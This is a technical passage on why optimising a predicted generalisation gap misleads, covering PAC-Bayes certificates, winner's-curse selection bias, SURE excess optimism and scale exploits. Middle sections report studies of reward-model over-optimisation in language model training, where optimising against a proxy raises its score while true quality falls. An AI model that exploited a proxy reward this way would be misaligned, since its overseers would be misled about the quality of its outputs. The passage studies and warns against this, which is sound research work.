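A guarantee for one network chosen in advance no longer holds if someone searches many networks for the one with the best result. If the guarantee for each of 1,000 networks fails with a probability of 5%, about 50 guarantees can be expected to fail, and the search is likely to pick a network whose guarantee failed.

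The PAC-Bayes bound avoids this problem because it holds for all distributions $Q$ at once. With a probability of at least 95% over the random draw of the training set, no distribution violates the bound. The guarantee therefore holds however training chooses $Q$, even by minimising the bound.

The proof shows how this is possible. For any quantity $X(w)$ and any distribution $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}[X(w)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\big[e^{X(w)}\big]$$

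Let $X(w)$ be $2n$ times the squared difference between the true and training loss. Only the last term, the logarithm of an expectation under the prior, still depends on the training set. Because the prior was fixed before anyone saw the data, this expectation is at most $2\sqrt{n}/\delta$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The expectation does not involve $Q$, so the same event covers every $Q$. Dividing by $2n$ and taking the square root gives the standard bound.

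The divergence loosens the bound to account for training's freedom to choose among networks. If the prior gives equal weight to 1,000 networks and training picks one of them, the divergence is $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9. With 1,000 training examples and $\delta$ = 5%, the bound allows a gap of up to 8.4 percentage points. For a single network chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality allows up to 3.9.

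A fitted gap predictor has no such term, so nothing limits its error on a network trained to have a low predicted gap.

The guarantee holds only if the prior does not depend on the examples used to calculate the certificate and new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Anyone who tries several priors and keeps the best certificate must also account for that choice. Like any PAC-Bayes bound, the certificate covers only the noisy networks.

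### Certificates compared with test error

In principle, training on a bound removes the need to hold data out. All the examples help to train the network, and some or all of them are also used to compute the bound that certifies its error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call this self-certified learning. They report that their networks' test errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were competitive with those from ordinary training, so the drop in accuracy can be small.

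The certificates are less satisfactory, especially on harder tasks. An early version of the work, *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019), found a small difference between certificate and test error on MNIST, but its first experiments on CIFAR-10 gave certificates three times the test error. The 2020 paper reports much tighter certificates than earlier work.

A prior centred on the random initial weights usually makes the divergence large, because training has to move far away from it. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore also train a prior on part of the data and calculate the certificate on the rest. The final network can still use all the data, but the method starts to resemble an ordinary holdout.

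In the extreme case, the prior is so good that further training hardly changes it. Suppose 25,000 examples remain for the certificate and the divergence is zero. The standard bound then adds 1.3 percentage points to the error rate on those examples. Using them as a test set instead and applying Hoeffding's inequality would add only 0.8 points.

This seems to happen in practice. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) states that on tasks as complex as CIFAR-10, the approach becomes equivalent to splitting the data into training and test sets, but with the added complexity of PAC-Bayes. It also reports that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from a conventional test set.

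Tighter certificates may not help explain generalisation either. Zhang and Louis mention the concern that optimising a bound makes it tighter but less insightful. If most of the improvement comes from a prior trained on the same task, the certificate shows that the network generalises but does little to explain why.

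## What goes wrong when the predicted gap is optimised

The PAC-Bayes bound stays valid when training minimises it, but most gap predictors and complexity measures have no such guarantee. Optimising one can produce a network with a small gap and a high error, or one whose predicted gap is low only by chance. Training can also lower a measure without changing any of the network's answers, or produce networks so unlike those in the predictor's pool that the predictions become meaningless.

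### A small gap with a high error

A classifier that gives the same answer to every image has an expected gap of zero, because it doesn't depend on the training set. With ten equally common classes, it gets 90% of both training and new images wrong. If the gap were the only training objective, this classifier would score better than an accurate network with a gap of 5 points.

The gap can be negative. A network that misclassified every training image but only 14% of new ones would have a gap of −86 percentage points, so minimising the gap alone rewards mistakes on the training data.

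The remedy is to minimise the sum of the training loss and the predicted gap, which equals the true loss if the prediction is right. The two terms need the same units and the same weight. Suppose network A misclassifies 2% of its training images and has a gap of 8 points, while network B misclassifies 8% and has a gap of 4 points. Their true errors are 10% and 12%, so A is better. If the gap is given double weight, A's total is 18 and B's is 16, so minimising the total favours B. If the gap is given 21 times the weight, the constant classifier has a lower total than either network.

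Measures such as the path norm and sharpness are not in units of loss or error, so someone has to choose their weight, usually with a validation set.

### The best of many noisy estimates

Suppose a search compares 1,000 candidates with the same training accuracy and picks the one with the lowest predicted gap. Suppose also that the true gaps and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The predicted gaps then have a standard deviation of about 1.41 points. The lowest of 1,000 normal values is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen candidate's predicted gap is on average about 4.6 points below the mean.

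Only part of this advantage is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a true value $X$ and an estimate $\hat X = X + Z$ with independent normal noise $Z$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

In the example both variances are 1, so half of the apparent advantage is real. The winner's true gap is about 2.3 points below average, and the other 2.3 points of its apparent advantage are luck. The table shows the same calculation for searches of different sizes, in points below the average gap.

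| Candidates | Winner's apparent advantage | Winner's true advantage | Best candidate's true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

With a less accurate predictor, the winner looks better but is actually worse. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 1, the winner among 1,000 candidates would look 7.2 points better than average but be only 1.4 points better.

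Picking the network with the lowest predicted gap can still be the right decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that someone who only wants the best option needs to identify it but doesn't need to know its exact value. In the table, larger searches find truly better networks, even though they overstate the winner's advantage more.

The choice of candidate can also be wrong if the predictor is less accurate for some candidates than for others. Suppose candidate A's predicted gap is 4 points below average, with a typical error of 1 point, and candidate B's is 5 points below, with a typical error of 2. By the formula, A's expected true advantage is 2 points and B's is only 1. One should therefore shrink each prediction towards the average before comparing them, which requires knowing how large the errors are.

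### How optimistic SURE becomes after selection

For Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), statisticians have worked out the size of this bias in several cases. Tibshirani and Rosset study a family of fitting methods with different settings $s$ and choose the setting $\hat s$ with the lowest SURE value. They call the average amount by which SURE underestimates the error of this choice the excess optimism:

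$$\mathrm{ExOpt} = \mathrm{Err}(\hat s) - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SURE}(\hat s)]$$

It also limits how bad the choice can be. If $s_0$ is the setting with the lowest true error, then

$$\mathrm{Err}(\hat s) \le \mathrm{Err}(s_0) + \mathrm{ExOpt}$$

This holds because the lowest SURE value is never above the SURE value for $s_0$, which on average equals the true error of $s_0$. The argument works for any unbiased estimate of error, including error on a held-out set. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the same bias in decisions that minimise an average over past data, and proposes a general correction.

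The size of the excess optimism depends on how freely the search can adapt to noise. Tibshirani and Rosset prove that it is at most $4\sigma^2$ in total for methods that shrink all fitted values by a common factor, however many outcomes there are. They also study regressions that choose which variables to include when none has a real effect. If the variables have a fixed order and the search only decides how many to keep, the excess optimism is below $20\sigma^2$. If the search can pick any subset of $p$ uncorrelated variables, Leo Breiman's rough estimate is $0.84p\sigma^2$.

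With 1,000 outcomes that are pure noise with a variance of 1, and 1,000 uncorrelated variables, a freely chosen subset has an average SURE value of about 0.74 per outcome, but an error of about 1.57 on fresh outcomes. Using no variables would give an error of 1.00. If the variables must enter in a fixed order, the search still compares about 1,000 models, but the excess optimism is less than 0.02 per outcome.

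One part of this work contained a mistake. Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021), in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*, found that the general bound for choosing among subsets left out a term for the interaction between the real signal and the noise. The missing term is zero when there is no signal, so the error does not affect the figures above. When there is a signal, their corrected bound for a set of $|S|$ candidates is of the order of

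$$\sigma^2\sqrt{r_\star \log |S|}$$

as long as $r_\star$ is at least about $\log |S|$. Here $r_\star$ is the lowest achievable error in estimating the true means, divided by $\sigma^2$. With 1,000 candidates and an $r_\star$ of 700, the square root is about 70, a tenth of $r_\star$, although the bound also contains an unspecified constant. The main conclusion therefore survives "with a few tweaks": if the best candidate's error is large compared with $\log |S|$, choosing by SURE does almost as well as knowing the best candidate. Cauchois and colleagues also extend the result to other methods, such as averaging over nearest neighbours.

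To correct the reported error, Tibshirani and Rosset simulate new outcomes from the chosen model, repeat the whole selection on each simulated dataset and measure the average bias. The correction worked reasonably well in their simulations but tended to underestimate the bias when there were many parameters and a real signal.

These guarantees require an estimate that is unbiased for every candidate before selection. A predictor fitted to one pool of networks may be consistently wrong about another kind of network, in which case neither the bounds nor the simulations apply.

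### Lowering the measure without changing the answers

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its hidden margins tenfold without changing its outputs. This causes only modest errors when comparing networks trained in similar ways, but it is more serious when the predicted gap is used as a training penalty. Rescaling doesn't raise the training loss, so gradient descent will rescale the layers if that lowers the penalty. The penalty then falls steadily while the true gap stays the same.

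The scale of the weights can also drift without a penalty on it, as in the equivalent training schedules described earlier. Zhang and Louis suggest that the path norm keeps changing after training accuracy reaches 100% because larger scores still reduce the cross-entropy, and that Adam amplifies this drift.

The usual remedy is to use a measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as a normalised margin, but this prevents only the exploits its designers knew about. In the earlier ReLU example, the distance to the boundary was 2.2 and the square root of the layer's total variation was 4, which gave a normalised margin of 0.55. Suppose 12 of the 16 units of variation came from a hidden unit that the next layer ignores. Training could switch that hidden unit off without changing any of the network's answers. The square root would fall to 2, and the normalised margin would double to 1.1.

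Measures that use only a network's outputs avoid this problem. For example, rescaling the weights does not affect accuracy on synthetic images or the predictions of Neural Complexity, Lee and colleagues' learned gap predictor.

Zhang and Louis want researchers to test every new measure for such weaknesses. They propose varying the optimiser and learning rate, checking whether the measure reflects the difficulty of the dataset or the share of wrong labels, and seeing whether it keeps drifting once the training error is zero. To compare optimisers, they suggest measuring each network at the same stage, for example when it first reaches 100% training accuracy. These tests would expose many unreliable measures. However, the tests use ordinarily trained networks, so they could miss a loophole like the ignored hidden unit, which matters only when networks are trained to enlarge the margin.

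### Networks unlike those in the pool

A fitted predictor can be accurate for the kinds of network in its pool and badly wrong about others. Suppose a regression predicts the gap, in percentage points, from two statistics of the margins, the third quartile $q$ and the upper fence $u$:

$$\hat g = 14 + 20 \ln q - 22 \ln u$$

In the pool, $u$ is always about 1.5 times $q$. For $q = 1$ the predicted gap is 5.1 points, and doubling both statistics lowers it by 1.4 points, as it should. The large coefficients do no harm because the two terms nearly cancel.

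Training that minimises this formula can lower the prediction much further by raising $u$ alone. With $q = 1$ and $u = 2.2$, the predicted gap is −3.3 points. Since the fence $u$ lies 1.5 times the interquartile range above $q$, this requires the first quartile to fall from 0.67 to 0.2. Training would reduce the predicted gap by moving many of its examples closer to the decision boundary, although according to the theory of margins they should move away from it. The numbers are invented, but the regression that Jiang and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-100 has large coefficients of opposite sign for $q$ and $u$.

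The predictor's accuracy on its pool does not reveal this problem, nor does its accuracy on further networks from the same source, because hardly any of them have such an unusual combination of margins. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about models that predict the effects of treatments. In its theoretical example, the treatment with the best predicted outcome has no real benefit, even though the model is accurate, past treatments were assigned at random and the analysis uses sample splitting. The optimiser selects a treatment that looks beneficial only because of the model's errors where data are sparse.

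Gradient descent is probably more prone to this than architecture search. A search of NAS-Bench-201 can only choose among 15,625 architectures, all trained in the ordinary way, whereas gradient descent can adjust millions of weights in whatever combination lowers the predicted gap.

### Over-optimised reward models

Hardly anyone has measured what happens to a gap predictor as optimisation against it gets stronger. Neural Complexity comes closest, but Lee and colleagues did not vary the strength of optimisation to see when the true loss would start to rise. The best measurements come from training language models with reward models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward.

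Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

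They optimised the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

To describe the curves, they measured how far optimisation had moved the distribution of answers from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-$n$ this is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores closely followed

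$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000.

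Noisy estimates alone cannot explain the decline. If the errors are independent and normal, as in the example of 1,000 candidates, stronger selection always improves the true result, though by less than the estimated improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either the errors have a different distribution or something else is also going wrong. For example, optimisation may reach answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

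Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any distance from that model, although the researchers caution that this result could depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also described these methods' results well, and correcting for a preference for long answers did not remove the problem. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also reports that over-optimisation persists across these training methods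 and in selection among finished answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how strongly one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed divergence from the original model. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the results with an R squared of 97% to 99%.

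It implies that the divergence $K$ should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons justifies a $K$ about 25% larger and raises the achievable gain by about 12%. Optimising past that value of $K$ risks making the true result worse.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a reward model, which supplies the whole objective, a gap predictor supplies only part of it. The rest is the exact training loss, so a bad predictor cannot easily lead training to a network that fails on its training data, provided that the predicted gap has a lower limit. Lee and colleagues needed such a limit in their image experiments. A bad predictor can still lead training to a network that fits its training data but has a large gap.

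Gap predictors are also often fitted to less data. Gao and colleagues had up to 90,000 comparisons, while many pools for gap predictors contain only a few hundred networks, because each network has to be trained. This should make gap predictors easier to exploit. But a regression on 20 margin statistics is much simpler than a reward model with millions of parameters, and may have fewer errors that training can exploit.

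The divergence applies to choosing the best of $n$ randomly drawn architectures, with the same formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would have different values, and nobody knows whether the curve would have the same shape. When a penalty changes a network's weights instead, the divergence has no obvious equivalent. The reward-model results therefore suggest that a gap predictor's benefit could peak and then decline, but we can't use them to predict when.

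### Retraining, limits and proven bounds

One remedy is to measure the true gaps of the networks that optimisation produces, add these networks to the pool and refit the predictor. In the invented regression above, adding a few networks with $u = 2.2$ and large true gaps would correct the coefficients. Neural Complexity uses this method while its predictor is still learning, and the architecture search ZAPS similarly updates its predictor with the true accuracies of the candidates it has chosen.

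Retraining works well for predictors that fail on unusual networks, but every round needs labelled held-out data and more training runs. The next round of optimisation can also exploit a new error in the predictor. The only evidence that this process has converged is agreement between the predicted and measured gaps of newly optimised networks. Retraining doesn't help if the predictor's inputs cannot distinguish a network that exploits an error from one that actually generalises better.

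Another option is to optimise less, by comparing fewer candidates, giving the penalty a smaller coefficient, stopping early or keeping the weights close to those of an ordinarily trained network. Training is then less likely to reach networks on which the predictor fails, but some of the possible benefit is lost. The best stopping point depends on the predictor's errors. Aouad and colleagues show how the limit on optimisation should grow with the amount of data, but finding its value for a gap predictor would require held-out data to measure true performance.

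A proven bound is the only remedy here that guarantees a limit on the error after unrestricted optimisation without fresh data. Even changes of scale are harmless, because if training finds different weights that give a tighter PAC-Bayes bound, the new bound is as valid as the old one for the noisy networks it covers. However, the bound can be far above the true error.

### Reusing a validation set instead

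A search can also exploit the noise in validation accuracy, but this noise is easier to control because it shrinks as examples are added. Suppose 1,000 candidates again have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the search compares them on 1,000 validation examples. If any two networks differ in whether they are right on about 6% of the examples, the independent part of the error in each network's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. The winner appears about 3.7 points better than average but is actually about 2.8 points better. With 4,000 examples, it appears 3.4 points better and is actually 3.1 points better.

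Rescaling a network's weights cannot change its validation accuracy if its predictions stay the same. Validation accuracy is also unbiased for any network chosen without using the validation set, however unusual its architecture or optimiser. But choosing networks repeatedly with the same validation set gradually fits them to its examples, and in the experiments of Den Ottelander and colleagues, stronger architecture searches overfitted those examples more.

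The bias can be large when the validation set is tiny. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving mathematics problems. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of examples. With 16 examples, the final score on this set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out examples. With 256 examples, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

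After the first round, most proposed changes were harmful. With 16 validation examples, the true advantage of a round's winner over the other proposals was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. Larger validation sets reduced this overestimate and led to better instructions for classifying questions, but not for solving mathematics problems. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not reliably improve the final result.

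When there is no further data, statistical corrections can account for the selection. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes one that gives valid uncertainty ranges for the best of several candidates, even when their errors are related. Such a correction suits validation scores, whose random errors statisticians understand well, but it would not detect a gap predictor's systematic error on an unfamiliar kind of network.

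### A final test set

Testing the chosen network on labelled examples that were not used for any choice can reveal all four problems. The test measures the network's true error directly, whether its predicted gap was low because of luck, a change of scale or an error in the predictor. Finding out whether optimising the predicted gap was worthwhile also requires testing a network trained without that optimisation.

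In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 fresh test examples were enough to remove the average bias in the reported improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. That error is larger than many of the gains from regularisers and architecture searches, so a small test set may detect a serious failure but be too noisy to confirm a small improvement.

The test set needs to be used only once, so it can be smaller than the data a search would need for thousands of comparisons. But if someone changes the penalty because of the test result and trains again, the next network needs new test examples.
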